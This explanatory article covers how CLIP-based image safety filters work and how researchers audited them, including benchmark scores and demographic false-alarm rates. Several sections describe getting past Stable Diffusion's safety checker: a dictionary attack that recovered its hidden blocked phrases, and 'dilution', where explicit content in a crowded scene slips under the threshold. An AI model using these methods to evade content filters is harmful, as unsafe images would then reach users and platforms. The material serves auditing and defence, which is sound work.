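# Auditing embedding-based content safety filters by analysing their internal features

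## How an embedding-based safety filter decides

An image safety filter is a program that classifies images, or the written prompts used to generate them, as acceptable or unacceptable. Online platforms run these filters on uploads, developers of image generators run them on prompts and outputs, and people who assemble training data run them on millions or billions of images scraped from the web. Many of these filters are embedding-based. A general-purpose model first turns the image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector) arranged so that things with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter then classifies the image from the embedding alone.

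The general-purpose model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared popular image safety classifiers, and four of the five conventional ones it included ran on CLIP. The exception was NudeNet, whose developers trained a network specifically to detect nudity, using roughly 160,000 labelled images.

### How CLIP places pictures and words in one space

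CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. To train them, Radford, Kim and colleagues gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the public internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each, so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

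Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 picture-caption pairs, none of them labelled as safe or violent. Pairing every picture with every caption in the batch gives 32,768 correct matches and over a billion wrong ones. For each picture, the procedure converts its similarity to every caption into a probability, and penalises the encoders when the true caption's probability is low. It does the same for each caption across all the pictures, and averages the two penalties. Over many batches, the vectors of true pairs come to point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs move apart.

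The result is a shared space in which a photograph of a dog on a beach lies close to a sentence describing that scene. A person can therefore define a visual category in words. Radford and colleagues sorted photographs into a thousand kinds of object by embedding the name of each kind and giving each photograph the name whose vector lay closest. This reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, without using any of the test's 1.28 million labelled training examples. Safety filters use the same approach, with descriptions of unwanted content in place of object names.

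"Closest" here means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. If an image has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and a phrase has the embedding (1, 2, 2), the dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, each vector has length 3, and the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. A second phrase at (2, −2, −1) also has length 3, but its dot product with the image is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so its cosine is 0, which counts as unrelated. Doubling the image vector to (4, 2, 4) changes neither cosine, because the cosine depends only on direction. Most of the CLIP embeddings in the filters below have 768 coordinates, but the arithmetic is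 the same.

### Reference vectors with thresholds

The best-known filter of this type is the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. The developers didn't document the checker, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out its logic from the source code (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022). The checker passes each generated image through CLIP's image encoder and compares the embedding with 17 reference vectors, which are fixed embeddings of concepts the developers wanted to block. CLIP's text encoder produced these vectors, so each one represents a word or short phrase, but the developers published only the vectors and not the text.

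Hugging Face, the company whose software library distributes the checker, has put the code online, and it comes down to one line of arithmetic per concept:

score = cos(image, reference vector) − threshold + adjustment

The adjustment is normally 0. If any of the 17 scores rises above zero, the checker flags the picture, and the user gets a black image instead. Adding a reference vector can therefore never reduce the number of blocked pictures. The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, far below the 0.89 of the worked example, so a fairly slight alignment between a picture and a phrase counts as a match. The scores of a blocked picture and an allowed one can differ by a few thousandths.

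Three further "special care" vectors, which stand for depictions of children, make the filter stricter. When a picture matches one of them, the adjustment becomes 0.01. Take a picture whose cosine with some blocked concept is 0.185, against a threshold of 0.19. Its score is −0.005 and it passes. With a special-care match the score becomes +0.005 and the checker blocks it. A special-care match alone blocks nothing. (The pseudocode in the appendix of Rando and colleagues prints this adjustment the wrong way round; their main text agrees with the code.)

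### Trained heads

A designer can also use labelled examples instead of words to set the boundary. CLIP stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change, and a small classifier on top, called a head, learns to turn embeddings into scores. The simplest head, a linear probe, multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the image if the total passes a cutoff. MultiHeaded, one of the classifiers compared by Qu and colleagues, has five linear heads, one each for sexually explicit, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its training set was only 800 labelled pictures, all from image generators.

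A linear probe is more similar to Stable Diffusion's checker than it looks. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the probe's weighted sum is the cosine between the embedding and the vector of weights, times a constant. So the probe also compares each image with one fixed direction, but that direction is learned from labelled images rather than taken from a phrase.

LAION, an organisation that publishes very large collections of images with captions, built a detector with a somewhat bigger head for sexual content and nudity, or "NSFW" (not safe for work) material. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, a code reference for a toolkit that includes the detector, lists its layers. They convert 768 input numbers to 64, then 512, then 256, and then a single number, which a final function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The layers have about 214,000 trained weights in total. The steps between them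 are nonlinear, so the detector's boundary can curve, and no single direction sums up what raises its score. Qu and colleagues are therefore using the term loosely when they classify the detector as linear probing.

### Two learned poles

Q16 starts from written phrases but, like a probe, is trained on labelled images. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) introduced it in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* and named it after an item in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. They used CLIP to embed two sentences, one saying that the image is about something positive and the other that it is about something negative. Keeping CLIP frozen, they then adjusted the two text embeddings by gradient descent to separate the labelled images as well as possible. The labels came from the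 Socio-Moral Image Database, which contains 2,941 images rated on a moral scale by 2,716 people. Images with low ratings served as inappropriate examples and images with high ratings as counterexamples. Sixty training images were enough for an accuracy above 90%.

The rule needs no threshold. An image counts as inappropriate if

cos(image, negative pole) > cos(image, positive pole)

With both poles scaled to length 1, this is the same as checking whether the image's dot product with the difference (negative pole − positive pole) is above zero. Q16 is therefore also a linear probe, whose direction is the difference between two learned prompts. After the adjustment, the poles don't have to match any sentence a person could write, so nobody can tell what the criterion is by reading them, as they could with a phrase.

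### Filters on the prompt

The designs so far take an image as input, but *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the user's prompt. Text-to-image models already contain a text encoder, often CLIP's, and Latent Guard adds a small trained layer on top of it. For each concept on a blocklist, the layer produces one vector from the concept alone and another from the prompt, with extra weight on the prompt's words that relate to the concept. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors exceeds a threshold for any concept, the system blocks the prompt.

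The filter needs the extra layer because raw CLIP embeddings do not separate safe prompts from unsafe ones well. When Liu and colleagues plotted these embeddings in two dimensions, the two groups were mixed together. Most of a prompt's words have nothing to do with the forbidden concept, but they all affect the embedding. To address this, the researchers had a language model write unsafe prompts around a list of concepts, then rewrite each one with the unsafe part removed and the rest intact, so "a man gets murdered" is paired with "a man gets kissed". Training moves the first prompt towards the concept "murder" and the second away from it. In a plot of the trained layer's output, the safe and unsafe prompts separate clearly. CLIP's embedding therefore already contained the information needed to tell them apart, but a plain cosine with the concept's name did not pick it up.

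An operator can change the blocklist without retraining anything, but the filter's accuracy depends on the list. When Liu and colleagues deleted half of it at random, accuracy on an outside set of prompts fell from 79% to 60%.

### Where the filters sit

A prompt filter such as Latent Guard checks the prompt before generation. This takes about a millisecond, whereas generating a picture takes seconds, and a refused request uses no further computing time. But a generator can produce an unacceptable picture from an innocuous prompt. Stable Diffusion's checker can catch such pictures because it examines the output after generation, though the computing time used to generate rejected pictures is wasted.

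The remaining place to use a filter is before both of these, when training data is cleaned. According to Qu and colleagues, LAION ran its own detector and Q16 over its datasets to report unsafe images, and researchers have used MultiHeaded to estimate how much of several public collections is unsafe. A false alarm after generation withholds one picture from one user, but a false alarm in data cleaning removes an image from the training data of all later models. If the false alarms cluster on some subject, those models are trained on fewer images of it. Researchers also use Q16 and NudeNet to judge the safety of image generators by scoring their output, so these filters' errors affect published safety results too.

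LAION's detector is still in use in 2026. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* documents it as a stage in NeMo Curator, the company's toolkit for preparing training data, and the toolkit's 26.04 release includes it. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* says the filter is meant to keep a generative model "from learning to produce unsafe material". The pipeline loads the images, computes a 768-number embedding for each with OpenAI's CLIP, passes the embeddings to the detector and drops every image that scores above a cutoff, 0.5 by default. NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores and set the cutoff for their own purpose. The detector's only input is the embedding, and the documentation notes that the stage "cannot extract embeddings from raw images".

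### What a borrowed embedding saves and what it brings along

Embedding-based filters are attractive mostly because they need little extra computation. Training the largest vision-transformer version of CLIP took Radford and colleagues 12 days on 256 graphics processors, while Liu and colleagues trained their added layer in about half an hour on one. That layer has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the text encoder, which was already running. A data-cleaning pipeline can use each embedding several times, and LAION's head is so small that, as NVIDIA points out, it fits on the same processor as the embedding model and can score each batch as soon as the embeddings exist. A filter built on a frozen CLIP also needs few labelled examples of unsafe images, which are unpleasant and expensive to collect.

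Vision-language guards are safety classifiers built on models that take an image as input and generate text. They are now a common alternative, partly because a classifier with fixed categories needs retraining whenever the policy changes, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues. These guards need more computation to run. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the large general-purpose models as too slow and costly for moderation at scale, and the small ones as often less accurate than traditional classifiers.

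A CLIP-based filter computes f(E(x)), where x is the image, E is CLIP's encoder and f is the rule that turns the embedding into a verdict. If E gives two images the same embedding, f must give them the same verdict, so no choice of f can recover a distinction that CLIP discards. CLIP's training rewards the encoders for whatever helps to pick the right caption out of 32,768, which puts little pressure on them to keep details that captions seldom mention.

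It is hard to tell how much information CLIP discards. Radford and colleagues found it weak at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car and reading traffic signs, but they tested it with categories defined by text. On most datasets, a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings scored 10 to 25 percentage points higher, so some of the weakness lies in the phrase rather than in the embedding. A single word is a poor description because it can be ambiguous ("crane" is both a bird and a machine) and because captions in the training data are rarely one word long. Putting the word into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Stable Diffusion's checker takes its reference vectors from single words and short phrases, so it is exposed to this problem in a way that a trained head is not.

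The embedding also carries much information that a safety filter doesn't need. CLIP learned to recognise text and actions, and gained some ability to guess where a photograph was taken, without being trained specifically for any of these tasks. All of this information can shift a cosine or a head's output. Text recognition is the most awkward case, because the words on a T-shirt or a shop sign can affect a score meant to reflect what the picture depicts. CLIP learns to spot text from web captions, which often repeat the words printed in an image (*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, 2023).

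Switching to another version of CLIP may not remove such traits. Other groups have trained their own versions on public data, but LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select the two billion pairs in its widely used LAION-2B dataset, so models trained on that dataset still depend on OpenAI's. Stable Diffusion's checker and LAION's detector also both use the same version of OpenAI's model, ViT-L/14, so a blind spot in that encoder affects both a picture generator and the cleaning of training data.

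### Listed and tracked concepts

A filter's listed concepts are the ones its designers chose to block. Its tracked concepts are those whose presence in an image changes the filter's score, whether or not anyone intended it. For Stable Diffusion's checker, the listed concepts are the phrases behind the 17 vectors, which Rando and colleagues recovered and found to be all sexual. The checker tracks any concept that lies partly in the direction of those phrases in CLIP's space. A filter that barely tracks a listed concept will miss images of it. Tracking an unlisted concept can cause false alarms or, if the concept lowers the score, let unsafe images through.

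Q16 shows how broad the second set can be. When Schramowski and colleagues ran it on about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, it flagged 40,501. The most frequent classes were gas masks (797 images), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), but it also flagged 554 ticks and 397 spiders. Some of the other flagged pictures were gruesome, including several that earlier hand checks had missed. But few people would call a photograph of a spider inappropriate, and Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect the views of the people who rated the training images, as well as what CLIP learned from the web. They recommend having a person review the flagged images instead of deleting them automatically.

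Counts like these still do not establish that Q16 flags pictures because they contain spiders. The flagged pictures might share something else, such as a dark background or a dead animal. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers look inside the model for units finer than the whole picture, called features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to one recognisable property, such as printed text or bare skin. Researchers can calculate how much a feature adds to an embedding's dot product with a reference vector, and compare that with what the background or the subject adds.

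An audit of an embedding-based filter aims to find which features raise or lower the score, how well those features match the listed concepts, and how much of the score the named features leave unexplained. It should also test whether removing a feature changes the verdict as the calculation predicts, since a direction that seems to represent "printed text" may also respond to other things. The findings may not make the filter harder to evade, because an attacker can use a list of tracked concepts as easily as a defender can.

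## What reverse engineering one deployed filter revealed

Outsiders could inspect Stable Diffusion's safety checker more closely than most filters because everything was public except the phrases behind its 17 reference vectors. After Rando and colleagues recovered those phrases, outsiders could compare what the developers had chosen to block with what the filter did in practice.

### Recovering the hidden phrases

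The researchers treated each reference vector like a hashed password. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, which is a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble. But an attacker who steals the hashes can hash every word in a long list and look for matches. This is called a dictionary attack, and it works when the secret is easy to guess, as the phrases in a nudity filter are.

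CLIP's text encoder always turns the same phrase into the same vector, so a correct guess has a cosine similarity of 1 with the stored vector. These vectors protect the phrases much less well than a real hash would, because phrases with similar meanings produce similar vectors. The similarity score therefore shows how close a wrong guess is, while the hash of a wrong password reveals nothing. When no single word matched exactly, the researchers combined the best-scoring words by hand.

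Rando and colleagues' slowest step was identifying which version of CLIP the developers had used, which they eventually found in unmerged code changes. The search took about a minute on a graphics processor that rents for less than a dollar. It recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly, and its best guesses for the other two had cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. It also recovered two of the three special-care phrases, which all describe children, and its best guess for the third had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

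After the paper came out, someone pointed the researchers to a plain list of the phrases in a LAION repository that no documentation linked to. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. The guess with a cosine similarity of 0.93 was more general than the real phrase, so two phrases can have a very high cosine similarity and still differ in a way that matters to a safety team. LAION's list also had five special-care phrases where Stable Diffusion uses three, and nobody has explained the difference.

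### What the list left out

All 17 phrases are sexual, so the filter does not check for violence, gore or any other disturbing subject. It let through pictures of killings and starvation that Rando and colleagues generated, including some in which the victims were children. The special-care vectors made no difference, because matching one only makes the filter stricter about the 17 sexual concepts.

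The researchers chose these test pictures by hand and did not try to measure how often violent images pass the filter. They hardly needed to, because the list of phrases already shows that the designers never built the filter to block violence, which a large benchmark could only have suggested.

Application developers had no such list. Stability AI's August 2022 announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a safety classifier that "understands concepts and other factors in generations" and removes outputs a user may not want. A developer who built a children's drawing app on the model could reasonably have assumed that the classifier would remove gore.

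### Blocked pictures that the list does not explain

The recovered phrases are less helpful for explaining false alarms. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 15 times, with different random starting points, for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The filter blocked 8 of the 15 attempts, though the pictures were not explicit. It blocked none when the researchers replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". All the blocked pictures they published crossed the threshold for the same general label for adult material.

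They attribute this to an unexpected association in CLIP's embedding space, where pictures of Trump lie close to that label. That may well be right, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. Changing the name makes the generator draw a new picture, which may also have a different pose or more bare skin. Editing only the face in an existing image would be a cleaner test. Fifteen attempts is also a small sample.

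Stranger false alarms include some abstract images, shared by a Twitter user, that matched both a special-care vector and sexual concepts. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) describes getting a black square instead of a picture of dolphins. Boykis could conclude only that the image's embedding must have been close to that of one of the 17 phrases. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a later project with the same first author as the Q16 study, cites the filter's high false positive rate as the reason for not using it to score images.

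The 17 phrases identify the concepts the filter lists, but not most of the concepts it tracks. Nobody reading them would predict trouble with politicians or dolphins. To find the remaining concepts, an auditor has to decompose the image's embedding as well as name the reference vector.

### Why a busy scene can hide a small unsafe part

The filter also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to catch. Rando and colleagues found that explicit material was more likely to pass when it occupied only part of a scene full of unrelated things. One such scene got through about half the time. They call this dilution and explain that an image with many details has an embedding far from that of any single phrase.

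An experiment by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, a paper on rewriting embeddings as sums of named concepts, gives an idea of the geometry. They placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter. They then embedded the two pictures and the combined canvas, and looked for the weights that best satisfied

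w₁ × (first picture) + w₂ × (second picture) = combined canvas

If CLIP averaged the embeddings of the two pictures, both weights would be 0.5. For pairs of ImageNet photographs the mean weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and two other image collections gave almost the same result. But the cosine between the weighted sum and the canvas's true embedding was only about 0.76. Squaring that gives 0.58, so the two pictures' embeddings left roughly two fifths of the canvas's embedding, by squared length, unaccounted for. Half of the canvas was blank, unlike most photographs, and Bhalla and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

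Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, reach a similar rule by mathematics. Suppose that an encoder has embeddings u₁, u₂, …, u_M for pictures of single objects, all of length 1. A picture of the first two objects together should have an embedding z that is similar to u₁ and u₂ and dissimilar to the rest, so the best z maximises

z · u₁ + z · u₂ − (z · u₃ + … + z · u_M)

This equals z · (2u₁ + 2u₂ − S), where S is the sum of all M embeddings. If the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, they cancel and S is close to zero. The best z then points along u₁ + u₂, the same direction as the average. However, Bhalla and colleagues found that real CLIP image embeddings crowd into a cone, with mostly positive cosines between them. The proof therefore describes an ideal encoder, and real CLIP follows the rule only loosely.

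Even so, the rule shows how a picture with an unsafe part can score below a filter's threshold. In an invented example, a filter has one reference vector and a threshold of 0.25. One part of a picture has a cosine of 0.30 with the reference vector, so the filter would block that part if it appeared alone. The other part is harmless and has a cosine of 0.10 with the reference vector. The cosine between the two parts is 0.4.

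- The average of the two parts has a dot product of (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20 with the reference vector.
- Its length is √((1 + 1 + 2 × 0.4) / 4) = √0.7, or about 0.84.
- Its cosine with the reference vector is 0.20 / 0.84, or about 0.24.

The image as a whole passes the filter. If it has three harmless parts instead of one, each scoring 0.10, and every pair of parts has a cosine similarity of 0.4, the image's score falls to about 0.20.

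The same arithmetic can cause false alarms, where the filter blocks a harmless picture because several of its parts are slightly similar to the same phrase. The average of two different directions is shorter than either, and cosine similarity divides by length, which raises the score. If two parts each score 0.22, each passes alone, but if their average has length 0.84, together they score 0.22 / 0.84, or about 0.26, and the filter blocks the picture.

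Crowding also weakens the match in ordinary photographs. Kang and colleagues compared each image from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, with the name of every labelled object in it. The average cosine similarity fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the names matched the photograph no better than they matched images of random noise.

Object size also matters. *DetailCLIP* (2022) found that CLIP got steadily worse at retrieving images by the objects in them as the largest object took up less of the picture. A dominant object can weaken CLIP's response to the others. In examples from *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP barely responded to people in images dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus.

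Equal weights are thus a generous assumption for a small object, especially one near the edge of the image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The models chose among four descriptions, and the correct one named both items. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion's checker, was right 94.2% of the time when the object sat on the furniture, near the centre of the image. When the object was beside or underneath, accuracy fell to 76.7%, with four times as many errors. This 17.5-point gap was the smallest among the 17 models tested; the largest was 56 points. Models also did worse with off-centre objects in artificial images where every object was the same size, so position alone has an effect.

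Chew and colleagues traced the loss to the last stage of the encoder. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches, computes a vector for each, and combines information from the patches in a separate summary vector. In the images they examined, the patch vectors still drew on objects near the edge, but the summary vector drew mostly on the centre. The filter receives only the summary vector, so it may be unable to detect an object that the patch vectors represent.

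### Checking regions separately

Rando and colleagues suggest cutting the image into components and running the safety check on each. In the invented example, the unsafe part would score 0.30 by itself and the filter would block the image. Cropping also makes a small object larger and moves it towards the centre, which should help with the other two weaknesses. As alternatives, they mention filtering prompts and retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

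Checking parts of an image separately is an older idea than CLIP filters. *Pornographic Image Recognition via Weighted Multiple Instance Learning* (2019) checks 11 regions: the whole image, plus the four corners and the centre at each of two smaller sizes. If any region looks pornographic, the system flags the image and stops checking. *VModA* (2025) zooms in on regions of interest. Its published examples include a bullying scene, at the edge of what looks like surveillance footage, that the methods it was compared with had missed. Two hand-picked examples do not establish a success rate, but averaging would hide the harmful content in images like these.

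This protection takes more computing time, because a safe image needs all 11 checks instead of the original filter's one. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If every region of a harmless image had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the image would have about a 10% chance. The real increase would be smaller because overlapping regions tend to be wrongly flagged together. A designer would probably still have to raise the thresholds, which would remove some of the protection.

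Choosing which regions to check is also difficult. A 224-by-224-pixel image contains over 600 million possible rectangles, so *DetailCLIP* selects a much smaller set meant to cover objects of every size. Software that finds the outlines of objects avoids fixed grids, but *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) notes that it can split one object into several pieces or merge several into one. Some images are unsafe only because of how their parts relate, and checking each region separately would miss this.

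Marking objects without cropping them has worked less well for this encoder. When Chew and colleagues drew red boxes around detected objects, several models became more accurate on off-centre objects, but OpenAI's ViT-L/14 stayed at 76.7% on those and dropped to 87.6% on central objects.

### Whether to publish what a filter blocks

The developers gave two different reasons for hiding the phrases. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had integrated the model at Hugging Face, they were told the aim was to limit users' exposure to explicit language. The public documentation, in a passage natolambert added in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, says the concepts "are intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

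The security reason for secrecy looks weak, given that an attack took a minute and cost less than a dollar. Dilution doesn't require knowing the phrases, and anyone who generated a few violent pictures would have discovered the gap in coverage. The checker also ran on the user's own computer. In its announcement, Stability AI invited users to adjust the checker's settings and described it as a way to remove pictures they might not want. That purpose is reasonable, but it doesn't require keeping secrets from the user.

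Rando and colleagues accept that sparing people explicit language is a valid aim, but think the harm of secrecy outweighs it. They cite a long-standing principle of computer security that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Without documentation, developers could not tell that they needed a separate filter for violence, and outside researchers could not easily suggest improvements. Hidden lists also let companies block political or other content unnoticed, a concern people had already raised about OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. The researchers want companies to publish known failures in a regularly updated register, as software makers do with security flaws, and to name a contact for reporting new ones.

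A sentence saying that the filter covers nudity and sexual content but not violence would have told developers what they most needed to know without using any explicit words. In the discussion under natolambert's addition, one user asked for "at least broad hints" of what the filter detects besides nudity. The thread ends with a question to two colleagues about whether they could add more information.

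The case for secrecy would be stronger for a filter that, unlike Stable Diffusion's checker, had no large gaps and ran on a company's own servers. An attacker would have to probe such a filter one request at a time, so a detailed list of its criteria could save a lot of work.

### Whether the filter has changed

The filter that Rando and colleagues studied appears to have stayed the same. CompVis, the Munich research group that hosts the original model, uploaded the filter's weights on 20 August 2022. As of March 2025, the only later entries in the filter's history were two from February 2023, which added the weights in another file format. The filter had no description in September 2022. It has since gained one, but in a copy of CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, many fields, including the one for the developer, read "More information needed".

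Later models did not always include the checker. A reply in samulik's forum thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, said that version 2.1 did not have one in its configuration and that users could attach the old one by hand. Another user who tried this got no verdict on very explicit images until an update to the software library fixed the problem. The old design also spread to other projects. In January 2025, Hugging Face was hosting another developer's app that contained the same code, with its slots for 17 and 3 vectors.

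Stability AI now puts more weight on other measures. *Stable Safety* says that the company removes unsafe images from the training data of the models it develops on its own, which is close to what Rando and colleagues recommended as more effective than any output filter. It also filters prompts and outputs on its hosted services. The company's transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 says that it built its own text filters and image classifiers, and describes their targets only as violations of its usage policy. Those filters may be much better than the 2022 checker, but they run on the company's servers, so outsiders have no reference vectors to download and cannot repeat the 2022 dictionary attack.

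## What benchmarks and bias audits show about missed and wrongly blocked images

Few filters can be inspected as closely as Stable Diffusion's checker. A tester who sees only a filter's verdicts can still run labelled images through it and count the misses and false alarms. These tests use images that nobody has optimised against the filter, so they measure how well it works in ordinary use.

### What UnsafeBench contains

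Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench in 2024, and papers on newer filters still report scores on it. They searched for 158 unsafe terms in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, most of them made with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results and dropped the images they could not judge, such as blurry ones. That left 10,146 images, 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe. The unsafe images fall into 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and spam. The safe images turned up in the same searches, so many probably look more suspicious than a typical upload.

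The labels are uncertain. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between annotators from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.47. Given the mix of labels, this means two annotators agreed on roughly two images in three. Disagreements were settled by majority vote, so some of a filter's recorded errors are on images that the annotators also disagreed about.

Before scoring the classifiers, Qu and colleagues used each one's documentation and training data to decide which of 11 categories it covered. Stable Diffusion's checker and NudeNet covered only sexual content, LAION's detector covered sexual content and harassment, and MultiHeaded covered five categories. Q16 covered nine, but not sexual content. None of these five conventional classifiers covered spam. The researchers also tested three general-purpose vision-language models, GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, by asking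 them whether each image was safe, and treated them as covering all 11 categories.

### Reading the scores

The benchmark's main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Filters that make very different errors can have the same F1 score. Suppose a test has 100 unsafe and 100 safe images. One filter catches 90 of the unsafe images but also flags 50 safe ones. Another catches 60 unsafe images and flags no safe ones. Both have an F1 of 0.75.

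On sexual images, Stable Diffusion's checker had an F1 of 0.833 for real pictures and 0.727 for AI-generated ones, or 0.785 overall. That was the best result among the conventional classifiers, while GPT-4V, the strongest model in the comparison, reached 0.847. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the checker on all of UnsafeBench's categories, and it scored only 0.320, mostly because it covers a narrow range of content.

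Even an F1 of 0.785 is no better than a filter would get by blocking every image in the benchmark's sexual category. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 unsafe and 371 safe images in that category, so blocking them all would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.79. The checker is much more useful in practice than this comparison suggests, because most images on an ordinary platform are safe and F1 gives no credit for correctly letting them through. But scores in this category need to be well above 0.79 to be informative.

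F1 scores were lowest for hate, harassment and self-harm, where the classifiers that covered them averaged below 0.5. For hate, Q16 had the best F1 score, 0.533, against 0.423 for GPT-4V, but it missed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V missed 14.4%. GPT-4V's F1 score was lower because it flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. A platform that cares most about misses would prefer GPT-4V despite its lower score. There were 58 hateful images that both classifiers missed, some of which showed neo-Nazi tattoos.

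### Paintings, grids and surroundings

LAION's detector and NudeNet, like Stable Diffusion's checker, did worse on AI-generated sexual images than on real ones. MultiHeaded, whose training images all came from image generators, did better on the AI-generated ones (0.815 against 0.692). Qu and colleagues attribute much of this to training data. Training data can't fully explain the result for Stable Diffusion's checker, which has no trained head. Its worse performance on AI-generated images must come from CLIP, the reference phrases, or other differences between the two sets of images, such as the number of borderline cases.

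When the researchers grouped the misclassified images by similarity, AI-generated pictures in an artistic style and AI-generated grids of four or nine small images stood out. To test whether these traits caused the errors, they took 40 real images, half sexual and half violent, that the classifiers had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each image as an oil painting at six strengths, and also rebuilt it as 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grids of smaller images. Discarding cases where editing had changed the content left 17 originals and 153 variations. LAION's detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger and the grids finer.

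The sample had only seventeen original images, and the classifiers got all of them right, so any change could only lower the score. Still, random errors would not be expected to increase steadily as the style got stronger. The grid result also fits CLIP's weaker response to small objects. The researchers did not include Stable Diffusion's checker, so its drop on AI-generated images remains unexplained.

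The policy determines whether a painted nude that passes the filter counts as an error. Qu and colleagues judged images by content regardless of style, but acknowledge that this is an open question. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, instead counted all artistic nudity as safe. They tested NudeNet and two other classifiers, none of them embedding-based, on 143 artworks that social media platforms had already censored. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of these, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. The most lenient classifier was no better at recognising art, since it also missed more than a quarter of a set of pornographic images, while the other two missed about 5%.

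The harmless parts of a scene can also affect whether a classifier detects nude or sexual content. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed these parts and found that classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content in a set of 36,000 images, depending on the classifier.

### False alarms on photographs of people

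A tester can measure false alarms without collecting unsafe images. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on photographs they assumed were safe. The classifiers were Stable Diffusion's checker, LAION's detector (with a cutoff of 0.7) and a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier that does not use CLIP. The photographs came from COCO and from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection gathered automatically from the web. Both sets had existing annotations for people's apparent gender and skin tone, and GCC also had annotations for apparent age. A control set of 11,685 pictures contained no people.

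LAION's detector flagged one control picture, but 2.1% of the COCO photographs and 7.5% of the GCC photographs. Something associated with pictures of people evidently raises its score. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 1.1% of the control pictures, 1.2% of the COCO photographs and 4.7% of the GCC photographs.

The false alarm rates on GCC, in percent, differed widely between groups:

| People shown | LAION's detector | Stable Diffusion's checker | Convolutional network |
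|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 18.5 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Men | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Lighter skin | 8.4 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Darker skin | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Aged 0–14 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Aged 15–29 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Aged 30–64 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

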